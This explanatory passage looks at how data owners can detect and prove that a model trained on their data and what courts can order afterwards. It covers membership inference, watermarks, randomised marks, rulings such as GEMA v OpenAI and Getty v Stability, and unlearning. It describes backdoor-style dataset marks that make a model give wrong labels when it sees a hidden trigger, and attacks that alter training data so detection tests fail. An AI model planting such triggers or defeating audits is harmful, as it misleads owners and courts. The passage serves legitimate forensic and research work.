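For a language model, the penalty is low when the model gives a high probability to each word that comes next. Suppose a model's average penalty on one of the archive's annotations is 2.1, and the archive has set τ at 2.5. The test flags the annotation, but it may have been easy to predict, as "Church, about 1910" would be for almost any model. To interpret the 2.1, the archive needs to know what the penalty would have been if the model had not been trained on the annotation.

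Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure the test's false accusation rate, which a court would want to know, for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would mean training the model many times without the annotation and counting how often the test still flags the model. Outsiders have neither the rest of the training data nor the exact procedure, and each run would be far too expensive.

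Researchers therefore compare the suspect text with texts that the model cannot have seen. The archive could use annotations it wrote after the developer stopped collecting data, but these mention later events and may differ in subject and style, so the model could predict the older ones better for those reasons alone. Comparing only texts from just before and just after the cut-off date removes much of this difference. But it also limits the test to a narrow window, and the developer may have last visited the archive's website long before that.

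Publishing a text changes the rest of the web, so even a comparison with unpublished drafts can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages.

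Similar items cause false accusations too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. In their example, an auditor presents a test result to a judge, and the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test is wrong about similar items. The archive could easily face the same problem, since many people have photographed the same harbour from the same pier.

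### How well the tests do on language models

Zhang and colleagues' argument would hold even for a very accurate test. Researchers have also measured the tests' accuracy on models whose training data they know. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many reference models, some with the suspect text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256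 barely changed it. Repeating texts during training helped more, raising the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744 when it saw half as many texts twice each.

Some earlier studies reported much higher scores, and *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to a likely reason. "Blind" methods, which don't use the model, can beat published tests on the same benchmarks just by detecting differences between the two groups of texts, such as their dates.

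*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), the most careful comparison so far, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. It matched training texts with comparison texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date, and discarded comparison texts that overlapped too much with the training data. The best methods scored 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, adjusts the model's penalty on a text to account for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. Scores improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion weights but not from 13 to 32 billion, so larger models may not make the problem easier. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts moved scores by up to 0.42, which could make a test that is only guessing look almost perfect.

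The developer can also interfere with the result. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that someone who controls the training data can alter it so that a test gives the wrong answer about a chosen item. Their attack made existing tests perform well below random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from unmarked data if the model can be made to reproduce it. The passage should be long, perhaps two or three sentences, and hard to guess, and the prompt should be too short to reveal it. A model that was not trained on the passage would almost never produce it by chance. *The New York Times* used evidence of this kind against OpenAI. A good summary of a book is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia. Models reproduce only a small share of their training data, so most owners cannot rely on this method.

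### Marks placed before release

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch rivals who copied them. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on a language model with 1.3 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens of training data. They inserted an invented passage at random points in each of several thousand books. Passages of 100 tokens were detectable with an AUC of 0.748 when they appeared 1,000 times in a book, but not when they appeared 100 times. Adding 1,000 copies would roughly double the length of an average book in the experiment. The copies can be hidden from readers in a web page's code, but not in a printed book.

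In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) instead spread one random string across many documents. The archive could hide such a string on every page of its website. To test a model, it would compare the model's penalty on that string with its penalties on thousands of other strings the archive could have drawn but didn't. Wei and colleagues tested the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, using random-looking codes already in its training data, and could reliably detect a code that occurred at least 90 times. BLOOM is more than a hundred times larger than the model in the trap experiment, which may explain why it needed so few copies.

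Images can carry dataset watermarks too. Li and colleagues' survey of dataset ownership describes backdoor watermarks, which teach a model to give a particular answer whenever a picture contains a hidden pattern. This deliberately makes the model wrong, and anyone who discovered the pattern could exploit it. Domain watermarks avoid the problem by teaching the model to correctly recognise strange-looking pictures that an ordinary model would get wrong.

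Some companies and researchers watermark text that a language model writes. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the program slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the text has more green words than chance would produce. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that the pattern leaves a trace in a model fine-tuned on the text. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which includes the same research, the trace was detectable when only 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. A model that was not trained on watermarked text would show such a trace less than once in 100,000 times.

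### The statistics of a random choice

Random marks avoid the problem of the comparison set because the owner creates the comparison before release. Suppose the archive writes two equally good versions of each of 100 annotations. One pair might be "Three women mend nets on the west pier" and "Three women repair nets on the west pier". The archive tosses a coin to choose which version of each pair to publish and keeps the other secret. Later it checks which version a suspect model assigns a higher probability.

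If the model never learned from the published versions, the coin tosses have no connection with its preferences. The model may find "mend" more probable than "repair" for reasons of its own, but the coin was equally likely to publish either. Each pair is therefore a 50–50 bet, however peculiar the model, and the model should prefer the published version in about 50 pairs. Suppose it does so in 70. The chance of an innocent model reaching at least 70 is:

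P = [C(100, 70) + C(100, 71) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 100, and 2¹⁰⁰ is the number of possible results of the tosses. The probability is about 4 in 100,000. A score of 60 would be much weaker evidence, because a model that was not trained on the data would score 60 or more about 3 times in 100.

A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent models will accuse about ten developers if the archive runs it on 1,000 innocent models. If ten other models did train on the data and the test catches them all, about half of the accusations will be false. With the coin tosses and a threshold of 70, the expected number of false accusations among the 1,000 is 0.04. For membership inference on a commercial model, the archive would not know whether the error rate was 1 per cent or 20.

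A model that wasn't trained on the archive's data would do this well about 4 times in 100,000. The probability that a particular developer didn't use the data also depends on other evidence, such as whether its crawler visited the website. The archive must also count every attempt. If it tries 25 versions of the test on one model and reports only the best, the chance of a false positive could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

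A real model would probably show a much weaker preference, especially if it saw each annotation only once. If it preferred the published version 52 per cent of the time, 100 pairs would be too few to distinguish that from chance. With 10,000 pairs, it would prefer the published version in about 5,200, which is roughly as unlikely by chance as 70 out of 100. The archive's 200,000 annotations are enough for this test, but somebody would have to write the second versions.

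Zhang and colleagues prove a more general rule. The owner draws one string at random from a set of candidates, publishes it, and later ranks every candidate by the model's penalty. If the model was not trained on the published string, the chance that this string ranks in the top k is at most k divided by the number of candidates. An owner who makes an accusation only when the string ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has a false accusation rate of at most 1 per cent. The rule assumes that publishing the string does not affect the rest of the training data. A hidden string of random characters meets this condition better than an annotation, which a local history blog might quote.

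Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, built a practical version of the test. A language model rewords each document several times, watermarking each version with a different key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner measures how much better the model predicts the published version than the average private one, and checks whether the difference across all documents is larger than chance would explain.

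Rastogi and colleagues inserted four sets of test questions, each less than 0.001 per cent of the total, once each into 6.7 billion tokens of training text. The test detected all four, and the probability of each result arising by chance was between 7 in a million and 7 in 10,000. It gave no false positives on models that had not seen the questions. Membership inference on the same data did no better than guessing. The test's main drawback is that the owner has to publish text reworded by a machine, which an archive might accept for its annotations but few novelists would accept.

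Coin tosses can also show which copy a developer used. The archive could make one set of tosses for its website and another for the files it sends to the university. The two sets would agree on about half of the pairs, so a model trained on the website's text might prefer the website's version in 70 pairs but the university's in only about 50. The archive could then tell whether the image company had scraped the website or obtained the university's files. The same test works on the downstream firm's copy of the university's model, because the trace is in the weights.

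### Marking one picture in a hundred

*DIP*, a method presented at a security conference in February 2026, is for people who sell data through a broker. The broker might resell the data to a developer without telling or paying the seller. The seller can mark only a few items, because the broker might notice if more were marked. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, sets the limit at 1 per cent.

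In one version of *DIP*, the seller adds a hidden pattern to 1 per cent of the pictures, then gives a fifth of those pictures one wrong label and the rest a different wrong label. A model trained on the collection learns to give these two labels, in roughly the same proportions, to pictures with the pattern. The seller later shows a suspect model 100 new pictures with the pattern and checks both the labels and their proportions. Checking the proportions helps when the mark is weak.

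When 1 per cent of the training data was marked, marked inputs produced the intended behaviour 89.4 per cent of the time on average across several image and text datasets. The marks lowered image classification accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. When the model returned only its labels, *DIP* could still detect use of the data with just 0.4 per cent of it marked, while the rival methods failed below 1 per cent. However, a pattern that warped each picture differently succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, and the label-only test could not detect it.

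*DIP*'s standard of proof is low. It flags a model if either of two checks gives a result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so in principle it could wrongly flag up to 10 per cent of innocent models. Wang and colleagues found no false accusations among the unmarked models they tried, but an owner who searches through 1,000 models needs a much stricter threshold. The experiments also measured the marked data as a share of everything the model was trained on. If the archive marked 2,000 of its 200,000 photographs and the image company mixed them with two billion others, the marked photographs would make up 0.0001 per cent of the training data, far less than the experiments tested.

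### Watermarks compared with loss-based tests

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (July 2026). They used 1,500 invented documents, such as news articles about events that never happened, and a language model with 1.7 billion weights. In the hardest version, they split the documents into 16 groups, each with its own watermark key, and tried to work out which groups each model had trained on. The loss-based test uses only the model's penalties, or losses. The table gives the AUC of each test.

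| Times the model saw each document | Watermark test | Loss-based test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loss-based test did far better here than membership inference did on OLMo 2. It scored about 94 documents together, and small differences in penalty add up over many documents. The low scores for single texts therefore understate how well an owner with a large collection could detect training on it. The test was also easier because nothing else in the training data closely resembled the invented documents, which is seldom true of real articles.

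In a larger run of about 10 billion tokens, the watermark test could not detect documents that the model trained on once, when they made up about 0.005 per cent of the text. It gave clear results only when the researchers trained a model from scratch and included the documents 8 or 16 times. The loss-based test was nearly perfect throughout.

The watermark test is still useful because its error rate can be calculated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues score the owner's key against up to a million other random keys, and its rank gives the chance of a false accusation. Loss-based tests can't provide an error rate without comparison texts or reference models, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot get. The coin-toss test combines the two approaches by measuring the model's loss and using the owner's own coin tosses to supply the comparison.

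In the same experiment, one of two keys gave raised readings even on models that had never seen the watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to try their keys on clean models first and choose one that gives no such readings. The watermark test also needs the model's prediction for every next token of the owner's text, which is easy to get from an open-weight model but slow and expensive to get through a company's online service.

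### Can the developer remove the marks?

Developers routinely delete repeated passages, often without any thought of watermarks, and this could easily remove a random string that appears on every page. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that differ slightly from copy to copy, which a search for exact repeats would miss. According to the paper, an informed and motivated developer could still remove them.

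*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking data with plausible passages about an invented entity and its attributes, rather than with strange text. The passages are designed to survive filtering and later rounds of training, and an owner can check for them by asking the model a question through an ordinary online service. The archive could invent a Whitby photographer and see whether a chatbot gives his invented birthplace. But an archive is supposed to be accurate, and a researcher might cite the photographer as real. If other websites repeated the story, a model could also learn it without using the archive's data.

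*DIP* held up well in tests with 13 countermeasures. The most effective cleaning method removed more than half of the marked pictures, but enough remained for detection. Combining that method with protective training weakened some marks further but severely reduced the model's accuracy. Alternative wordings would be even harder to remove, because neither version contains anything unusual. The developer would have to reword every annotation in its training data, including unmarked ones.

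Distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an old one, is a more serious objection. A hidden string almost never appears in a model's answers, so the new model would probably not learn it. A text watermark may survive distillation somewhat better. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a student model can learn to reproduce its teacher's watermark, although fine-tuning on normal text can remove it. But that teacher watermarked its answers deliberately. A model that has picked up a faint trace from a few documents passes on much less, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that such a model's own writing contained too little of the signal to detect reliably. The owner would have to test the old model, if it is still available, or obtain records showing how the developer made the new one.

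### Forged claims

A thief could also copy the archive's collection and claim to be its owner. *RAI2*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, proposes that owners register their datasets with a trusted third party, such as a copyright office. The owner deposits a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. If two people claim the same data, the one who registered first is treated as the owner. This protects only owners who register before anyone else can get the files.

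A genuine owner could also cheat. After testing a model, the archive could invent 100 "unpublished versions" to which the model assigns low probability and claim that it had written them years ago. To rule this out, it could deposit a fingerprint of all the pairs before publication. It could also announce that the numbers from a future public lottery, instead of coin tosses, would decide which version of each pair to publish, so that nobody could accuse it of always choosing the more natural one.

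### Getting the training records

Statistical evidence may be most useful at the start of a dispute, because a court can later order the developer to reveal what it trained on. In American lawsuits, this happens through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A claimant first has to make a plausible allegation, and a test result can support one. Discovery can then produce more detail than any test, including file lists, download logs and internal messages. The authors suing Anthropic learned from such records how many pirated books the company had downloaded.

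Discovery is slow and expensive. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers search its training data on computers it controlled. The lawyers told the court they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results. Developers usually obtain orders that keep the material confidential, so what one owner finds may not help another.

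Courts in the EU generally order less disclosure. Under a 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, an owner who has presented reasonably available evidence can ask the court to make the other side produce specific evidence it controls. A good result from a random mark would strongly support such a request, but a membership inference score of unknown reliability might not.

Some laws require disclosure without a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name the largest public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content, which for large companies means the top 10 per cent by volume. They don't have to list individual works or pages. Models released before August 2025 have until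 August 2027 to comply. If the archive's website is on the list, the archive learns that the provider scraped it, but not which photographs it copied. If the website is missing, the provider may still have scraped it, but not enough to have to list it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of items, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or licensed material. The law does not require a list of domains. If a developer confirms that its data includes copyrighted works, the archive learns almost nothing, because nearly every large collection from the web includes them. A bill introduced in the US Congress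 in April 2024 would have required developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they used, but it did not become law.

The most useful entry in an EU summary may be the name of a public dataset. For example, anyone with a copy of LAION's list of image links can search it for the archive's web address and find the individual photographs. The archive's licence with the university can go further than any of these laws by requiring the university to record which data went into each model and to show those records on request.

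## What can be done about a model trained in breach of a licence?

If the archive proves that the image company trained on its photographs without permission, that the university sold a product its licence forbade, and that the downstream firm runs the university's model, the archive could ask a court for money, for the destruction of the models or for changes to them. Much of the case against the downstream firm depends on whether the model's weights are a copy of the photographs, because the firm never held any other copy.

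### Munich: the songs are in the model

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT returned in answer to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court found the lyrics had been reproduced both in the model, which had memorised them, and in the text that the user saw. Copyright covers copies in any form, so the memorised lyrics counted as a copy even though the model held them as probabilities spread across its weights. The text and data mining exception did not cover them.

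The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled against the song generator Suno over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had entered only each song's title, lyrics and style, and Suno produced recognisable versions of the tunes. The court concluded that two versions of Suno's model, stored on German servers, contained the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the models to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard part of the original. Suno can still appeal.

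Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the OpenAI ruling stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the exception, since some memorisation is a by-product of training. This objection would be strong against a rule that treated every trained model as a copy of its data, but the Munich rulings cover only works that simple prompts can retrieve. The comparison with a JPEG is more doubtful, because a JPEG returns its picture every time, while GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The judges rejected one of GEMA's alternative claims because users could not reliably get a song on demand.

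### London: no copy in the model

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training, but it still objected to Stability offering the weights of Stable Diffusion for download in the UK. British law prohibits people from importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Getty argued that the weights were such a copy, even if the training took place abroad.

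The judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* accepted that the law can apply to something intangible, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, so a model is not exempt just because it is downloaded. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a games console's memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the game. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's pictures but had never stored them. According to the extracts in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she did not think that copying while making the model was enough.

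Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that the law does not require the article to contain an actual copy, and the judge who granted permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

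The two courts reached different results, but both asked whether the model contained the work. GEMA showed that the models could reproduce its songs, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* therefore reads the English ruling as applying only to models that do not store the relevant work. On that reading, a model that had memorised a photograph might be an infringing copy in England too. If Getty wins its appeal, English law could go further than the Munich rulings and cover models that have memorised nothing.

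### Running or importing somebody else's model

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German firm that downloads the university's model stores every photograph the model has memorised. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that rightsholders can seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use such systems, as well as from their developers. The archive would still have to prove that the model had memorised each photograph it claims for. In England, it would also have to show that the firm had reason to know of the infringement. Sending the firm a letter with the original photograph and the model's version of it would help to show this.

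Training abroad is a good defence in England under the current ruling, provided the imported model contains no copies, but it is much weaker in Germany. The Munich court also ruled on Suno's copying in the United States, applying American law. It found that all four fair use factors counted against Suno, partly because the outputs closely resembled the songs and Suno had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to get the songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States.

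The archive could not bring the same case. German law lets collecting societies bundle related foreign infringements into one lawsuit, but other rightsholders cannot use this route, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The archive could sue in Germany over copies on German servers, but would probably have to sue in America over training there.

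The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question in the Hungarian case about Google's chatbot, Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for the chatbot's infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court usually follows its advisers but does not have to.

### What Anthropic paid, and for what

The largest payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned how the company acquired books. Judge Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, but the claim over pirated copies was due for trial when Anthropic agreed to settle. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

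The settlement covered 482,460 books, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Bartz/Anthropic Settlement is still a hot mess*, so the fund comes to $3,109 per book. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. Owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, and unclaimed money goes to those who did claim. That leaves roughly $3,175 per claimed book before interest and administrative costs, and the author and publisher usually split this payment.

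American courts can award statutory damages without proof of loss, ranging from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. By comparison, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in 2024 in which an AI company would pay a licence fee of $5,000 per book for three years of training, split equally between author and publisher.

| Basis | Per book | For 482,460 books |
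|---|---|---|
| Minimum statutory damages | $750 | $362 million |
| Bartz settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars, a total that would require a much longer list of books. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, but the judge replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial.

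Anthropic paid less per book than HarperCollins's price, but it got less in return. HarperCollins's licence permits training for three years, whereas the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) only releases Anthropic from claims over its conduct up to 25 August 2025. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything its models produce. The payment is therefore poor evidence of what training rights are worth, especially as the judge had already held that training was fair use. The main lesson for developers is to buy their copies, because even an expensive book costs far less than the $3,000 Anthropic paid for each one.

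The class also left out many owners. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and excluded Books3, whose records were too poor to identify titles and authors reliably. Owners of another 1,802 works opted out, and some are suing separately.

An archive in the same position could recover less in statutory damages than the $200,000 licence fee. American law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting these damages, so a court that treated the collection as a single compilation could award at most $150,000. Some courts make separate awards for items that have economic value of their own, so an archive that sells individual pictures would have a better argument for separate awards.

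German courts often set damages at the fee the parties would reasonably have agreed. If the image company pays only what it would have paid anyway, it has little reason to ask for a licence first. In the Suno case the court declared that Suno owed damages but did not set an amount, and it ordered Suno to disclose how it had used the songs since July 2023.

Money is also the usual remedy against the university. The archive could claim the difference between the research fee and a commercial fee, or a sum the licence sets for this breach. It can claim money from the downstream firm only if running the model infringes copyright.

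### Which files Anthropic had to destroy

The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from those files. According to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's landmark copyright settlement* (2025), it must do so within 30 days of final judgment or of the end of any legal duty to preserve the files as evidence.

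Anthropic did not have to destroy any model. It certified that it had not used the pirated files in any commercial model, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Some class members asked the judge to order Anthropic to delete its models, but she overruled them because the remaining claims were about downloading pirated books, as Jenkins explains. The decision does not show how a court would treat a model whose training was itself unlawful.

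### Ordering a company to delete a model

The clearest precedents are American privacy cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it. In 2021 the maker of Ever, a photo storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

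These orders stop a company from benefiting from data it should not have had. They are of limited use to the archive as precedents because most were settlements that no court had to test, they enforce consumer and privacy law rather than copyright, and only the FTC can bring such a case.

The archive would have to use copyright law. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them. The second category may matter more, since a model that reliably produces a photograph could be a means of reproducing it even if a court does not consider the weights a copy. *The New York Times* asked for such an order in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, including for models that incorporate its articles. The EU's 2004 enforcement directive also provides for the recall and destruction of infringing goods.

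The usual objection to deleting a model is that one dataset may be a tiny part of an expensive model. Suppose the image company spent $50 million training on two billion pictures. The archive's photographs are 0.01 per cent of them, a share equivalent to $5,000 of the cost. Deleting the model would destroy 250 times the value of the $200,000 licence, along with what the company learned from pictures it was entitled to use. American judges weigh the hardship to each side before granting an injunction, and the EU directive requires remedies to be proportionate, so a court would probably not order the model destroyed.

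But ten thousand collections of the same size would make up the whole training set, and the company could tell every owner that their share was too small. A court could deal with this by hearing the owners together, or by giving the company a deadline to remove the material and ordering it to delete the model only if it missed the deadline.

The Suno judgment shows that a small share is not always a defence. In a case over six songs, the court prohibited Suno from storing the works in its model and from offering that model in Germany. Each breach of the order can cost up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026). However, Suno could keep the model in the United States and has since replaced its older models under the Warner agreement, so the order may affect it less than it first seems.

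Deletion suits the university's case better. If the archive's photographs were most of the model's training data, destroying the model would waste little else. The licence could also require deletion after a breach, as the Montreal benchmarking right does after testing. The archive could then ask a court to enforce that promise, but it would have to do so before the university published the weights.

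### Retraining without the data

A developer that wants to keep its product can remove the photographs from the training set and retrain from scratch. The new model will have learned nothing from them, provided no duplicates remain in the data, but the developer pays the full cost of training again.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the computing needed to retrain a model without one owner's data. The developer divides the data into parts, for example ten, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If one owner withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that owner's data, which takes about a tenth of the computing. The developer has to arrange this in advance, and the combined models often perform worse than a single model trained on all the data.

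Machine unlearning starts from the finished model instead. One common method adjusts the weights as follows:

minimise over θ: (average penalty on data to keep) − λ × (average penalty on data to forget)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training for the archive's photographs, so each step makes the model worse at predicting them. The first part keeps the model good at everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Making a model forget is attractive because it takes little computation. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. Their method took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training.

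This unlearning method needs a copy of the data the model is supposed to forget. If a court orders the image company to destroy the archive's photographs, it should therefore let the company finish any unlearning first. Otherwise, the archive will have to lend the photographs back.

### How researchers test unlearning

The fairest test of unlearning is to compare the model with one trained without the data from the start. That second model may still answer many questions about the subject correctly. Even without the archive's annotations, it would correctly answer that Whitby has a harbour, so one correct answer about Whitby does not mean that unlearning has failed.

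*TOFU*, a 2024 benchmark, tests unlearning with facts about 200 invented authors. Researchers train one model on all the facts and another on only those the first should keep. They then apply unlearning to the first model and test statistically whether its answers differ from the second's. *MUSE*, also from 2024, tested eight unlearning methods on real news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most reduced both word-for-word copying and knowledge of the text. But after seven of the eight, a membership test still clearly showed that the model had been trained on the text or had been tampered with.

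Roland and colleagues express the result as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to do equally well on the subject) ÷ (its full training)

A score of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as an ordinary model. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, because it had learned to write from the other stories. A model with its deadlines module switched off scored 0.61. The target score for an unlearned model should therefore be about 0.65 rather than zero.

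They also measure the score again after training each model on about half a million more tokens about the missing subject. A model that has lost the material has to learn it from the beginning, while one that has only stopped showing it improves quickly.

### Can the removed material come back?

Unlearned models have often failed tests of this kind. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported that models could regain 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that unlearned models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and that this rose to 83 per cent after a routine step that lets models run on cheaper machines. A customer could therefore bring back the archive's material by accident.

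Leaving data out of training has worked much better than unlearning it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with about 7 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the subject through as much as 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. In 2026 Roland and colleagues also found that unlearning held up substantially worse than leaving the data out. They add that even a model trained without the data will learn the subject if it is later trained on it for long enough. That matters less to the archive, because the later training would require its photographs or something very similar.

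In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues combined unlearning with distillation. They made a model suppress the unwanted material, then partly scrambled its weights and retrained them on the suppressed model's answers. The resulting model resisted recovery of the material about as well as one trained without it, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train that one. A developer would save some computing over starting again, but far less than with the one-hour method.

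Courts may struggle to decide whether a repair is good enough. If a court follows the Munich reasoning and orders the image company to stop storing a photograph, the company has to show that the weights no longer hold it. A failed attempt to extract the picture proves little, and the results above are a reason to test again after further training.

Output blocking is quicker than removing a song from a model, which the Munich court recognised is not easy. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers use filters and then license the material or retrain later versions without it. Filters leave the work in the weights, so they would not satisfy an order against storing it. The image company can make all these repairs because it runs its own model. The university can repair the version on its own server, but this does not change the copies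 it has already released.

### Weights that have already been released

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can remove only the copies it controls. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but other users continued to host copies.

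The archive could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take down the university's model. American law protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove infringing material after a proper notice, so they have a strong reason to act. But the notice has to identify an infringement, not just a breach of the university's contract, and the archive can do that only if the weights contain its photographs.

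A takedown also does not affect a firm that has already downloaded the model. The archive would have to find the firm and persuade a court that its copy infringes, then do the same for every other user. If the university publishes a repaired version, the firm can keep using the old one. If the firm obeys an order to delete its copy, it would also need to delete any model it has fine-tuned from those weights, since that model may still contain the photographs.

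Distilled models are even harder to act against, because they contain none of the original model's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on answers from its R1 model. All six would still work if every copy of R1 were destroyed.

For copyright purposes, a distilled model contains one of the archive's photographs only if the original model produced a close copy of it during distillation. Even if Getty wins its appeal, the archive would have to argue that the rule covers a model whose maker used no infringing copies directly. An order worded like the FTC's, covering anything derived even partly from the data, could reach a distilled model if the same company made it, but would not bind a stranger who had only asked the university's model questions. If the downstream firm replaced its copy of the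 university's model with one distilled in this way, and none of the answers reproduced a photograph, the archive could probably only claim money from the university.
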